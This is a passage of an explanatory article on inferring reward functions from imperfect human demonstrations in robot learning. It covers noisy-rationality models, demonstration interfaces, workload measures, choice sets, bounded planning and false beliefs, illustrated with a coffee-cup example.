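# Learning Reward Functions from Imperfect Human Demonstrations

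## What it means to learn a reward from imperfect demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from how they behave. Ng and Russell (2000) first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to work out what goals natural systems pursue. Engineers took up the idea because many tasks are easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a formula. The original formulation assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. People seldom behave optimally, and a learner that treats their mistakes as intended will learn to pursue them.

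*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table with a laptop on it. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm sometimes passes far from the laptop and sometimes close to it. Later, on its own, the robot keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. The person did care about the laptop but found it hard to manage everything at once, and nothing in the recordings shows whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or busy with the cup.

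### States, features and rewards

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the tilt of the cup and the position of the laptop. An *action* is a movement the arm can make from that state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that one performance passes through, with or without the actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person performed and a machine recorded as evidence of what the person wants. A *policy* is a rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action.

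A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour that may matter to the person, such as distance to the laptop. A *reward function* scores states, most simply as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Here each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. A trajectory's *return* is the sum of the rewards of its states. (Many methods also discount, which means they shrink later rewards.) Suppose each state earns 1 point if the cup is upright and loses 2 if it is near the laptop. A trajectory of three states with the cup upright throughout and the laptop near in one of them has a return of 3 − 2 = 1. If the cup also tips in one state, the return is 2 − 2 = 0. The *true reward* is the function that expresses what the person wants. Researchers know this function in simulations, because they wrote it, but they don't know it for a real person.

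*Reinforcement learning* starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. IRL infers the reward function from behaviour, and a robot can then run ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. *Behavioural cloning* is more direct, training a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without inferring a reward. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare IRL and behavioural cloning using the example of a car crossing a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it can fail at a junction the expert never visited. A learned reward can capture a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which still applies on streets that nobody demonstrated.

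### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

That advantage depends on finding the right reward, and behaviour alone does not identify it. The standard example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so whatever the person did counts as optimal. A learner that only has to find a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal may therefore accept this one, which contains no information about the task. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why no algorithm can simply be guaranteed to detect an agent with no preferences. Such an agent may behave exactly as an agent with preferences would, so a method that always recognised indifference would have to misclassify some agents that do have preferences.

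The scale of the weights is trivially ambiguous, because multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which trajectory is best. Other ambiguities matter more in practice. If the path that keeps the cup steadiest also runs farthest from the laptop, then a demonstration of that path fits a reward for steadiness alone, a reward for distance alone and any mixture of the two.

Ng and Russell proposed to break the tie by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This works when the demonstrator is better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the demonstrator is imperfect, there may be no single reward that makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. Apprenticeship learning, for example, looks for reward weights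 under which the expert outscores every policy tried so far. Gammelli and colleagues explain that with an imperfect expert, the optimisation may return weights of zero, which is the answer it was meant to avoid.

### The noisily rational person

Most current work therefore drops the demand that the person always picks the best trajectory and assumes only that better trajectories are more likely:

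P(trajectory) = exp(β × return) / (sum of exp(β × return) over all available trajectories)

This is the noisily rational or *Boltzmann* model. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to Luce's axiom of choice, from mathematical psychology, which implies that people choose an option with probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the formula above results. β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity all the probability moves to the best trajectories.

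If the person could have produced only the two coffee trajectories, with returns of 1 and 0, the probability of the better one at β = 1 is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718, or 73%. At β = 5 it is 148.4/149.4, or 99%. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference between the returns, so a mistake that loses a lot of return is rarer than one that loses a little. This seems a fair first description of how people err.

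The formula also breaks the tie with the zero reward. Suppose the person chooses between two equally steady paths, one clear of the laptop and one that passes near it in a single state, and takes the clear path ten times out of ten. This behaviour is optimal under both a reward of zero and a weight of −2 on nearness. Under the zero reward, each path has a probability of 50%, so the ten choices together have a probability of about 0.1%. Under the weight of −2, with β = 1, the clear path has a probability of 88%, and the ten choices together about 28%.

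Some ambiguity remains because doubling all the weights and halving β changes no probability. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. Many methods fix β in advance, which is risky because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting it too high is particularly harmful.

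*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) offers one justification for modeling people as Boltzmann-rational, borrowed from work on bounded agents. An agent starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited amount of energy, set by β, for investigating which of them yield high reward. Its best option is then a Boltzmann policy, and β can be read as a measure of effort. The model is also convenient because it covers more than demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same formula to a person who compares two trajectories and names the better one, and methods that learn from rankings rely on this.

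The formula above compares whole trajectories, but applying the exponential rule to each action in turn can give different results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this second version, which scores an action by the return that the best possible behaviour would collect after it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. Comparing whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Choosing action by action gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, and these probabilities change on the return trip even though the driver's preferences are the same.

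### Fitting the model to data

Maximum entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues introduced, reaches the trajectory version from another direction. It starts from a constraint: the model's trajectories must contain, on average, the same amount of each feature as the demonstrations. Many probability distributions satisfy this. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the constraint. When each action has a certain outcome, that distribution is exactly the Boltzmann formula, with β absorbed into the weights. (When outcomes are random, they use an approximation.)

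Fitting then means finding the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable. For each feature, the fitting procedure compares the average amount in the demonstrations with the average amount that the current weights predict, and raises the weight if the demonstrated average is higher or lowers it if it is lower. If the demonstrated cup tips less often than the model predicts, the update lowers the reward for tipping. The adjustment stops when the two averages match.

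Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They fitted the weights of road features such as speed, road type and turns on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The best result from the action-by-action model was 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning preferences at all rather than from the choice between the two versions. This is good evidence that the method predicts noisy human behaviour. But the score measures agreement with the drivers, so reproducing their bad habits raises it too.

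### How the learner inherits the demonstrator's faults

The same limit applies to ordinary IRL. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that IRL typically looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal, but the user needs to recover the demonstrator's intention, which may have been carried out badly. They acknowledge that maximum entropy methods tolerate limited and occasional errors, but the learned policy's performance is still tied to the demonstrator's.

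With only the two laptop paths to choose from, the fitted weight on nearness depends only on the share of demonstrations that keep clear of the laptop. Suppose the true weight is −2 and the person gives 100 demonstrations. If 88 keep clear, the fitted weight is about −2, which is correct. If the person ignores the laptop and 50 keep clear, it is zero. If the wide path requires an awkward reach and only 30 keep clear, it is ln(70/30), or about +0.85. The learned reward is then higher for going near the laptop. A robot that maximises it will go near the laptop every time, which is worse than the person, who did so in 70% of demonstrations.

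Apprenticeship learning guarantees that a policy will perform almost as well as the demonstrator if it matches the demonstrator's average features closely enough, whatever the true reward weights are (within a fixed bound on their size). This is useful when the demonstrator is good, but it doesn't protect against a poor one, because a policy that matches a poor demonstrator that closely will perform about as badly.

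### Five ways in which demonstrations fall short

Whether a fault does damage depends on the trace it leaves in the data, and mistakes of different origin leave different traces.

*Random slips* happen when the person's hand jerks or they misjudge a moment. These slips scatter the trajectories around the intended one. More demonstrations help because the scatter averages out. The Boltzmann model suits this case best.

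*Limited skill or strength.* Brown and colleagues mention that non-experts have difficulty guiding a robot by hand through a household chore. A heavy arm or an awkward reach causes similar errors in most of the demonstrations, so collecting more of them only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong reward.

*False beliefs.* The person may think that the laptop is an empty case, or that the arm will swing wider than it does. The demonstrations are then consistent and well executed, but they suit a situation that does not exist. A person who misjudges the arm acts on different assumptions from the learner's, and Skalse and Abate proved that even a slightly wrong assumption about how actions change the state can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

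A demonstrator with limited attention might, for example, watch the cup and forget the laptop. The neglected feature's values then vary widely across demonstrations while those of the other features vary little, so some methods give each feature its own rationality coefficient.

Some situations never arise in the demonstrations. If the laptop always stood at the far edge of the table, every demonstration kept clear of it without the person trying. The feature hardly varies, so the data contain almost no evidence about its weight, however skilled and attentive the person was.

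One recording session can easily contain several of these imperfections, and they need different remedies. Averaging corrects slips but doesn't help with situations the demonstrations never covered. A better model of the person can correct for weakness or a false belief, but only if someone knows it is there.

Learning a reward from imperfect demonstrations starts with judging the data by who gave the demonstrations, under what strain, and in which situations. The next step is to model the mistakes that such a person makes. With that model, or some outside judgement of quality, the learner can give the better demonstrations more weight or rank all of them from worse to better. Someone then has to find what the demonstrations leave undetermined and ask the person about it. Finally, before a robot acts on the learned reward, someone has to test it on behaviour that the demonstrations did not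 contain.

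## How effort, attention and physical difficulty change what people demonstrate

How hard it is to carry a cup past a laptop depends partly on how the person controls the robot arm. In *kinesthetic teaching*, the person takes hold of the arm and moves it while the motors cancel out its weight. In *teleoperation*, the person steers it from a distance with a joystick, a virtual-reality (VR) controller or hand gestures. A person can also do the task without a robot, using a bare hand or a hand-held gripper, while sensors record the motion.

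Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, put the device into the mathematics. In their account, a recorded action comes from

D(π(s), ρ)

where π is the person's own policy, ρ describes how the arm responds, and D is the distortion that the device adds. A learner that ignores D attributes the device's quirks to the person. Joysticks make it easy to move in straight lines, for example, so joystick demonstrations may suggest a liking for straight lines that the person doesn't have.

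### What each interface makes hard

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach a robot arm three tasks: dropping a peg into a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. The participants gave 168 demonstrations by hand, by joystick and by gesture, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times. The table shows the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

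| | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88.0%, 17 s | 83.0%, 20 s | 58.1%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 53.1%, 65 s |
| Gestures | 92.7%, 38 s | 72.2%, 42 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The joystick did best with the peg, which mainly requires a grasp from above. It lost its lead when people had to turn the gripper, because a joystick takes separate commands for moving and turning. Gestures produced noisy motion when people made fine adjustments to the angle. With only eight participants, the small gap between hand and joystick on the probe task means little, but the difference in time is large. Most failures happened because people mishandled the controls, not because they misunderstood the goal. Keeping a cup upright while moving it also requires fine control of angle, so people using a joystick would probably tilt the cup even if they cared only about keeping it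 upright.

Kinesthetic teaching records positions but no commands, because the robot's controller is off while the person moves the arm. The robot has to replay the motion to recover the commands. Li and colleagues had one demonstrator give 100 demonstrations of each task by hand, by VR controller and by spacemouse (a knob that steers the arm in every direction). Policies trained on the hand-guided data did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass. They did worse at pressing down the top of a sanitiser bottle, because replaying the positions did not reproduce the force. The robot needed a second, corrected replay, which made the recorded actions jerky.

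Recording people's own movements means they don't have to operate an awkward device. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), 24 people made a drawing both with a hand-held marker and by guiding a robot, and they reported significantly less workload with the marker. But a human hand can do things that the robot can't. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara gave 15 people a hand-held gripper tracked by motion capture. Without guidance, the participants often strayed outside the robot's workspace while inserting a peg and often exceeded its speed limit while tracing a circle.

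Takahashi and colleagues therefore told people which movements the robot could copy. They trained models of the robot's motion and compared the pose the person reached at each step with the pose the robot would reach:

feasibility = exp(−gap/σ)

The parameter σ sets how quickly the score falls as the gap grows. A step that the robot can copy exactly scores 1, and a gap of σ scores 0.37. Participants saw the scores on a screen after each demonstration, felt the handle vibrate during it, or received both kinds of feedback. Policies trained on demonstrations without feedback never inserted the peg and completed 26.7% of the circle trials. With both kinds of feedback, policies succeeded in 90% of the peg trials and 88% of the circle trials. Training for the feedback groups also discarded infeasible steps, but policies trained without that filter still reached 88% on both tasks.

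Even when the robot is present and the task succeeds, the equipment can affect the recorded motion. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes an operator who watches the arm through a delayed video feed, notices an overshoot too late, waits and then corrects it. The grasp succeeds, so a check for task success accepts the recording with its pause and detour. When the team trained policies on demonstrations with detours, the policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). This is plausibly because jitter is partly random, so training averages much of it out, while detours recur across demonstrations. The figures come from a company's own data and concern policies rather than rewards. But an IRL method that matches average features would also reproduce the detours,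 since they raise the average path length in the demonstrations.

### Measuring workload

Several of these researchers also asked participants how hard the work felt. They used versions of the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six subscales:

- *Mental demand*: how much thinking and attention the task took.
- *Physical demand*: how much bodily exertion it took.
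- *Temporal demand*: how rushed the person felt.
- *Performance*: how well the person thinks they did, scored so that a worse result counts as more workload.
- *Effort*: how hard the person had to work to reach that level of performance.
- *Frustration*: how irritated or stressed the person felt.

In the original procedure, the person rates each subscale from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 pairs of subscales, they pick the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a subscale is its weight. Suppose someone who has carried the cup by joystick gives 70 for mental demand, 60 for effort, 40 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 30 for frustration and 20 for physical demand, and picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, in that order. The weighted score is 800/15, or about 53. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average, known as the raw TLX,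 which here is 250/6, or about 42.

Other changes to the questionnaire make scores harder to compare across studies. Vanc and colleagues left out temporal demand and used a scale from 1 to 7. Their participants rated the mental demand of hand guiding at 1.71, compared with 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures, but the joystick had the lowest physical demand. The 12 students in Li and colleagues' study reported a similar trade-off. They found hand guiding less mentally demanding and less frustrating than teleoperation, but more physically demanding. Most preferred hand guiding for controlling the arm but would still choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection.

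The index records an impression after the fact. Someone so absorbed in the cup that they forgot the laptop may report performing well because they don't know what they missed. A single mental-demand rating for a whole session also can't show when attention ran short, or for which feature. A higher workload doesn't always mean worse data, either. In the circle-tracing task, Takahashi and colleagues found significantly higher effort and frustration among people who had only the vibrating handle. Policies trained on their demonstrations succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 60% for the group that had only the screen.

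There is less evidence on fatigue. The Maniformer team reports that operators became uncomfortable after about 62 minutes at a screen or 19 minutes in VR. These times are useful for planning shifts, but they don't show whether the demonstrations had deteriorated by then.

### Consistency and practice

Questionnaires provide little information about the quality of a recording, so some researchers measure the recording itself. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a proficient demonstrator does a task much the same way each time. They computed up to ten measures of each demonstration, including path length, jerk and the effort in the robot's joints, and took the range of each measure across a person's demonstrations. If five cup demonstrations have path lengths of 82, 85, 84, 110 and 83 cm, the range is 28 cm, but it falls to 3 cm without the 110 cm path. A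 clustering algorithm then sorted the sets of demonstrations into a consistent group and an inconsistent one.

Sakr and colleagues tried this in two studies of kinesthetic teaching. In one, 24 people moved a robot arm around a box to press buttons. In the other, 30 people moved an arm carrying a sealed bottle of liquid under an obstacle. The bottle task resembles the coffee cup because participants had to keep the liquid from reaching a line 2 cm above its resting surface. On the button task, models trained on consistent sets of demonstrations succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 24% for inconsistent sets. The rates for the bottle task were 79% and 25%. The gap was narrower when the bottle started from new places, at 81% and 49%.

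These differences are large, but the bottle score is partly circular because half of it rewarded low jerk, low acceleration and an upright bottle, and jerk was also used to measure consistency. Sakr and colleagues call the relationship "associative rather than causal". *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found that path length and jerk can track quality in isolated cases, but not reliably across tasks and datasets.

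If someone passes 5 cm from the laptop every time, a reward learner will treat that consistency as strong evidence that 5 cm is fine, even if the person would have preferred more room.

Practice made a clear difference in both of Sakr and colleagues' studies. Success on the buttons rose from 52% for models trained on people's first trial to 85% for their sixth. The improvement was significant between the two sessions, which were one to three days apart, but not within either session. Practice may also explain some of the improvement in Takahashi and colleagues' feedback experiment, because participants always demonstrated without feedback first, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 0 to 90%.

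Practice at moving the arm doesn't tell people which demonstrations the robot needs. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, ran two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, and found that teachers had difficulty giving effective demonstrations. Feedback based on a model of what the robot had learned improved teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180% over unguided teaching. (Efficiency here means how widely the robot can apply the skill, relative to the number of demonstrations.)

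### When the easy path looks like the preferred one

A practised person with a good interface can still leave a misleading record, because moving the arm costs them effort. In the earlier example the wide path needed an awkward reach, only 30 of 100 demonstrations kept clear of the laptop, and the learner inferred a liking for being near it. Let n be how much the person dislikes passing near the laptop and c the cost of the reach. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

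ln(clear demonstrations / near demonstrations) = n − c

so n − c = ln(30/70), or −0.85. A learner with no term for effort in effect sets c to zero and attributes the whole −0.85 to n.

Even with the effort term c added, the learner can't determine n and c from these demonstrations alone, because n = 2 and c = 2.85 fit them exactly as well as n = 0 and c = 0.85. It also needs demonstrations from a layout in which both paths take the same effort. If 88 out of 100 keep clear there, n is ln(88/12), or about 2, and c must be about 2.85. The robot can then drop c when it plans its own path, since the reach doesn't strain its motors.

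Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, included effort in the reward function so that a robot could anticipate the order in which a person would assemble a model aeroplane. The person's attitude to effort was therefore part of what they had to learn. They used ratings of each action's physical and mental effort. Two features of the reward recorded whether the person kept working on the same part or with the same tool. Four more multiplied each kind of effort by the fraction of the job done or the fraction left. For example, an action with an effort of 5 adds 1 to the "done" feature when a fifth of the job is complete and 4 when four fifths are, so a person with a high weight on that feature saves hard actions for the end.

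They fitted the weights to a short, six-step task with maximum entropy IRL and report that the weights carried over well enough to anticipate people's actions in a 17-step assembly. This supports treating effort as something people have preferences about and shows that IRL can include it, but it doesn't show that a learner can separate the demonstrator's effort from what they want a robot to do. This may be difficult in the cup task, because a slow, smooth path is easy on the person's arm and may also be how they want the robot to carry hot coffee.

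Measuring effort only as physical exertion would also miss some of a task's difficulty. In *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk*, Yildirim, Saeed and colleagues (2019) modelled how hard people think it is to build various block structures. They calculated physical effort from the energy needed to move the blocks. They used risk to represent the attention and precision the job demands, and calculated it from how often the finished structure fell in simulations that nudged each block slightly. Effort and risk together matched people's difficulty judgments and building times better than either did alone. Carrying a full cup of coffee takes little energy but a lot of care, so a measure based on the forces in the arm would understate how hard it is.

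Engineers can estimate some of the difficulty before anyone gives a demonstration. The Maniformer team used computer models of 25 two-armed robots to find which positions an arm could reach and at which angles it could hold a tool there. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, humanoid arms reached 55% of positions but covered only 41% of the combinations of position and tool angle. An arm may therefore be able to follow a path well clear of the laptop, but not while holding the cup upright. A person guiding that arm would have to compromise between avoiding the laptop and keeping the cup upright, and the recording would not show that the arm's limits forced the compromise.

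### Whether load removes particular features

It is well established that workload and demonstration quality differ between interfaces. The example of the cup and the laptop depends on the more specific claim that a person under load neglects particular features while still controlling the others. Methods that use variance to identify neglected features also rely on this claim, but the evidence for it is indirect.

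The closest experiment is by Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*. They asked 18 novices to put a mug in a box by controlling a simulated robot hand, and changed how the hand looked on the screen. One group of six saw its real shape. Another saw 11 coloured points at its fingertips and joints, and a third saw the same points with only those on the thumb and index finger in colour. Each group made 600 attempts. The first group succeeded 320 times, the second 352 and the third 441. Four experts who saw the real shape succeeded in 360 of 400 attempts. The third group also gave the most consistent novice demonstrations on four of five measures.

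The two sets of points differed only in emphasis (the coloured points also brightened near the mug), so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of attention. But success varied so much within each group that the difference between the group averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and Yamaguchi and colleagues ran no significance tests on it. They measured whether people got the mug into the box, not whether people neglected something they cared about.

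Demonstrations from the thumb-and-finger group gave the worst results of the three novice groups (46.3% success) when the trained policy received a three-dimensional scan of the scene, but the best (57.3%) when it received the positions of the points instead. The value of a demonstration therefore depends partly on whether the learner has access to what the person was attending to. The difference was larger in a Maniformer task where the robot had to choose which arm to use. Policies chose correctly only half the time, no better than chance, until the demonstrations included the operator's active search for the information needed to make the choice. Accuracy then rose to 100%. A reward learner would have the same difficulty if none of its features described what the person was looking at.

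In collection logs from the same team, novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements. This could be because novices can't attend to everything at once, but it could equally be because the controls are unfamiliar to them.

Giving people a second task is a more direct way to load their attention. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), participants tapped a rhythm from memory while steering a robot along a set path. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), participants drove a robot to a victim and back while judging whether pairs of rotated objects were identical, a task the researchers chose to make the driving worse. In both experiments, people were operating robots rather than teaching them.

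No published experiment appears to have tired people or given them a second task while they demonstrated, and then checked which features they controlled less well. Such an experiment would first have to establish what each person wanted, perhaps by having them compare finished trajectories without time pressure. The same person would then demonstrate the task with and without a second task. If the second task made the distance to the laptop erratic but the cup stayed level, that would be good evidence for giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, β. If both deteriorated about equally, a single lower β would describe the person well enough.

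## Choosing a model of the demonstrator's mistakes

A lower β is the simplest way to describe a person whose attention is overstretched. More detailed models describe someone who can't perform the best path, doesn't plan far enough ahead to find it, or has a false belief about which objects are on the table. Each model uses a different formula to turn preferences into imperfect behaviour, so the rewards a learner infers from the same recordings can depend on the model it uses.

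Suppose a person chooses between two equally steady paths and keeps clear of the laptop 7 times in 10. Call the difference between the returns of the two paths the *reward gap*. The Boltzmann model gives

β × gap = ln(7/3) = 0.85

The gap is therefore 0.85 if β = 1 and 0.17 if β = 5, because the demonstrations determine only the product of β and the gap. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only has to choose between these two paths, since the clear one has the higher reward for any positive β. It matters when the robot compares the gap with a number that wasn't learned from the demonstrations. For example, if an engineer has set a penalty of 0.5 for tilting the cup, the robot will tilt the cup to avoid the laptop if it assumes β = 1, but not if it assumes β = 5.

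### Fixing β or estimating it

Many methods set β to 1. This needs no extra data, and when all the evidence comes from one person giving one kind of feedback, a wrong β may only rescale the reward. But a learner that chooses from a fixed list of candidate rewards can't always rescale, and then setting β too high seriously harms learning. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues explain why in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a person's choice earns Δ less than the best option under the true reward, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × Δ). For a mistake that loses 2 points, this limit is 13.5% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 5, so a single such mistake almost rules out the true reward. Setting β too low mainly leaves the learner less certain than necessary. The paper recommends erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

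Researchers can estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell the person which reward to pursue, record what the person does, and pick the β that makes that behaviour most probable. Suppose they tell someone that passing near the laptop loses 2 points, and the person keeps clear only 7 times in 10. Then β is ln(0.7/0.3)/2, or about 0.42. If the same person later keeps clear 7 times in 10 while following their own wishes, the inferred reward gap between keeping clear and passing near the laptop is also 2 points. Each kind of feedback gets its own β, because it is usually easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to perform a good one.

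In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known rewards, and then inferred a new reward from five more. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy.

They also simulated people whose mistakes were systematic. Some undervalued later rewards, some judged a trajectory mainly by its most intense moment, and some overestimated the chance of a good outcome. Fitting β to their demonstrations helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. An optimist's fitted β changed with the reward they were pursuing, so a value fitted during calibration didn't carry over to a new task. Even where fitting helped, a learner given the exact bias often did far better. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model matched their behaviour closely,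 but about equally well under every reward, so the good fit was no evidence that the reward was right.

In a study of seven people, slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. This supports estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, but during calibration people have to adopt a reward that someone else has chosen. They may watch the laptop more carefully when an experimenter has attached a penalty to it than when they are carrying their own coffee. The fitted β would then be too high, which does more harm than one that is too low.

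### What the person was able to do

The sum in the Boltzmann formula covers every available trajectory. In most methods, these are all the trajectories the robot can perform, which may be far more than a particular person can make it perform. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) restrict the sum to the person's *choice set*, the trajectories that this person could have shown, and leave the rest of the formula as it is.

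In their example, a person using a joystick can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Suppose the learner considers two rewards, one equal to the share of coffee that stays in the cup and the other equal to the share that spills. The possible trajectories spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, β is 5, and the person demonstrates the one that spills 75%.

| Choice set | Probability of the demonstration if the person wants to keep the coffee | Probability if the person wants to spill it |
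|---|---|---|
| All five trajectories | 1.7% | 20.5% |
| Only 75% and 100% | 77.7% | 22.3% |

If both rewards were equally likely beforehand, a learner using all five trajectories assigns a 92% probability to the person wanting to spill coffee. With the smaller choice set, it assigns a 78% probability to the person wanting to keep the coffee. An effort penalty, as in the example of the awkward reach, makes a difficult trajectory less likely, while a restricted choice set removes it.

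No learner knows a person's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey worked out whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate it. Their proof assumes that the person always picks the best option in the set. A learner that overestimates the person's abilities can become certain of the wrong reward. Underestimating them can, at worst, leave only the demonstration in the learner's estimate of the choice set. The demonstration is then the best choice under every reward, so the learner learns nothing. For a robot carrying hot coffee, this is safer than learning the wrong reward, as long as someone notices that the robot has learned nothing.

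Waiting for people to reveal their choice set would take too long, because they try to show good trajectories. With β = 5 and only two possible trajectories, tilting the cup and turning it over, there is at most a 29% chance that a person turns it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from each demonstration. They add small random deviations, and they look for similar trajectories that need fewer joystick commands or in which the commands change less. They assume that the person could have produced any of these.

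They tested the method with ten students who steered a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. In one of the three tasks, moving the arm sideways also tilted the coffee cup. The method estimated the reward weights more accurately than both standard Bayesian IRL, which assumes that people can demonstrate anything, and a version that modeled only random deviations. But the researchers had designed all three tasks so that nobody could do them well, which suits the method best. The method treats each demonstration as the limit of what the person can do. If a skilled person deliberately passes 20 cm from the laptop and all the simpler paths pass closer, the learner may infer that 40 cm would have been better.

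### Limited planning

People can also miss a path that they are physically able to take. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that in the Boltzmann model an action's probability depends on how good the action is but not on how hard that is to work out. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it when the route is easy to find. If the route to the orange star becomes harder to find without getting longer, that person settles for the blue one. A Boltzmann learner cannot account for this change.

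Their alternative gives each person a planning budget, such as the number of moves they look ahead:

P(action) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(action | reward, b)

The learner fits the reward and the probability of each budget together. This is computationally practical for planning methods that improve an answer step by step, because a search ten moves deep also produces the answers for depths one to nine.

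Suppose a person loses 2 points by passing near the laptop, but plans far enough ahead to see the problem in only 53% of runs. In those runs they keep clear 88% of the time, as the Boltzmann model predicts for β = 1. In the rest they pick a path at random. Overall they keep clear in 0.53 × 0.88 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about 70%, of runs. The Boltzmann model alone would explain the same 70% with a gap of 0.85 points instead of 2. A layout in which the laptop is obvious from the start would help the learner tell the two explanations apart, because a person with limited foresight would keep clear more often there.

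Jacob and colleagues simulated maze walkers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. Their model predicted 44% of the next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. It recovered each walker's planning budget (the number of moves it looked ahead) almost perfectly, so they attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The simulated walkers followed the budget model exactly, so inferred rewards can be wrong even when the model of the demonstrator's mistakes is correct.

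The results with human data are closer. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by rating, compared with 43.8% for a search model that varied how far players trusted their first instincts. In a game where people described colours to a partner, the budget model was slightly better than a Boltzmann model when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill (84.0% against 83.9%) and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%). The inferred budgets seem to measure something real, since they rose with chess players' ratings and with the time allowed per move. But the goal in chess is known in advance, so success there doesn't show that the model infers unknown goals better.

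### False beliefs and inconsistent preferences

A demonstrator who plans well can still make mistakes because they have false beliefs about their situation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a person who updates their beliefs after each observation, averages the value of each action over the situations they believe possible, and chooses with Boltzmann noise. The learner infers the person's beliefs and preferences together.

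Suppose the person thinks there is only a 42% chance that the laptop is real rather than an empty case. If passing near a real laptop loses 2 points, the expected loss is about 0.85, and at β = 1 the person avoids the laptop 7 times in 10. A learner that assumes the person knew the laptop was real will infer a gap of 0.85 and protect the laptop too little. As with β, behaviour in this one situation determines only a product, here the product of the belief and the preference. Telling the person that the laptop is real and recording a few more demonstrations would let the learner separate the two.

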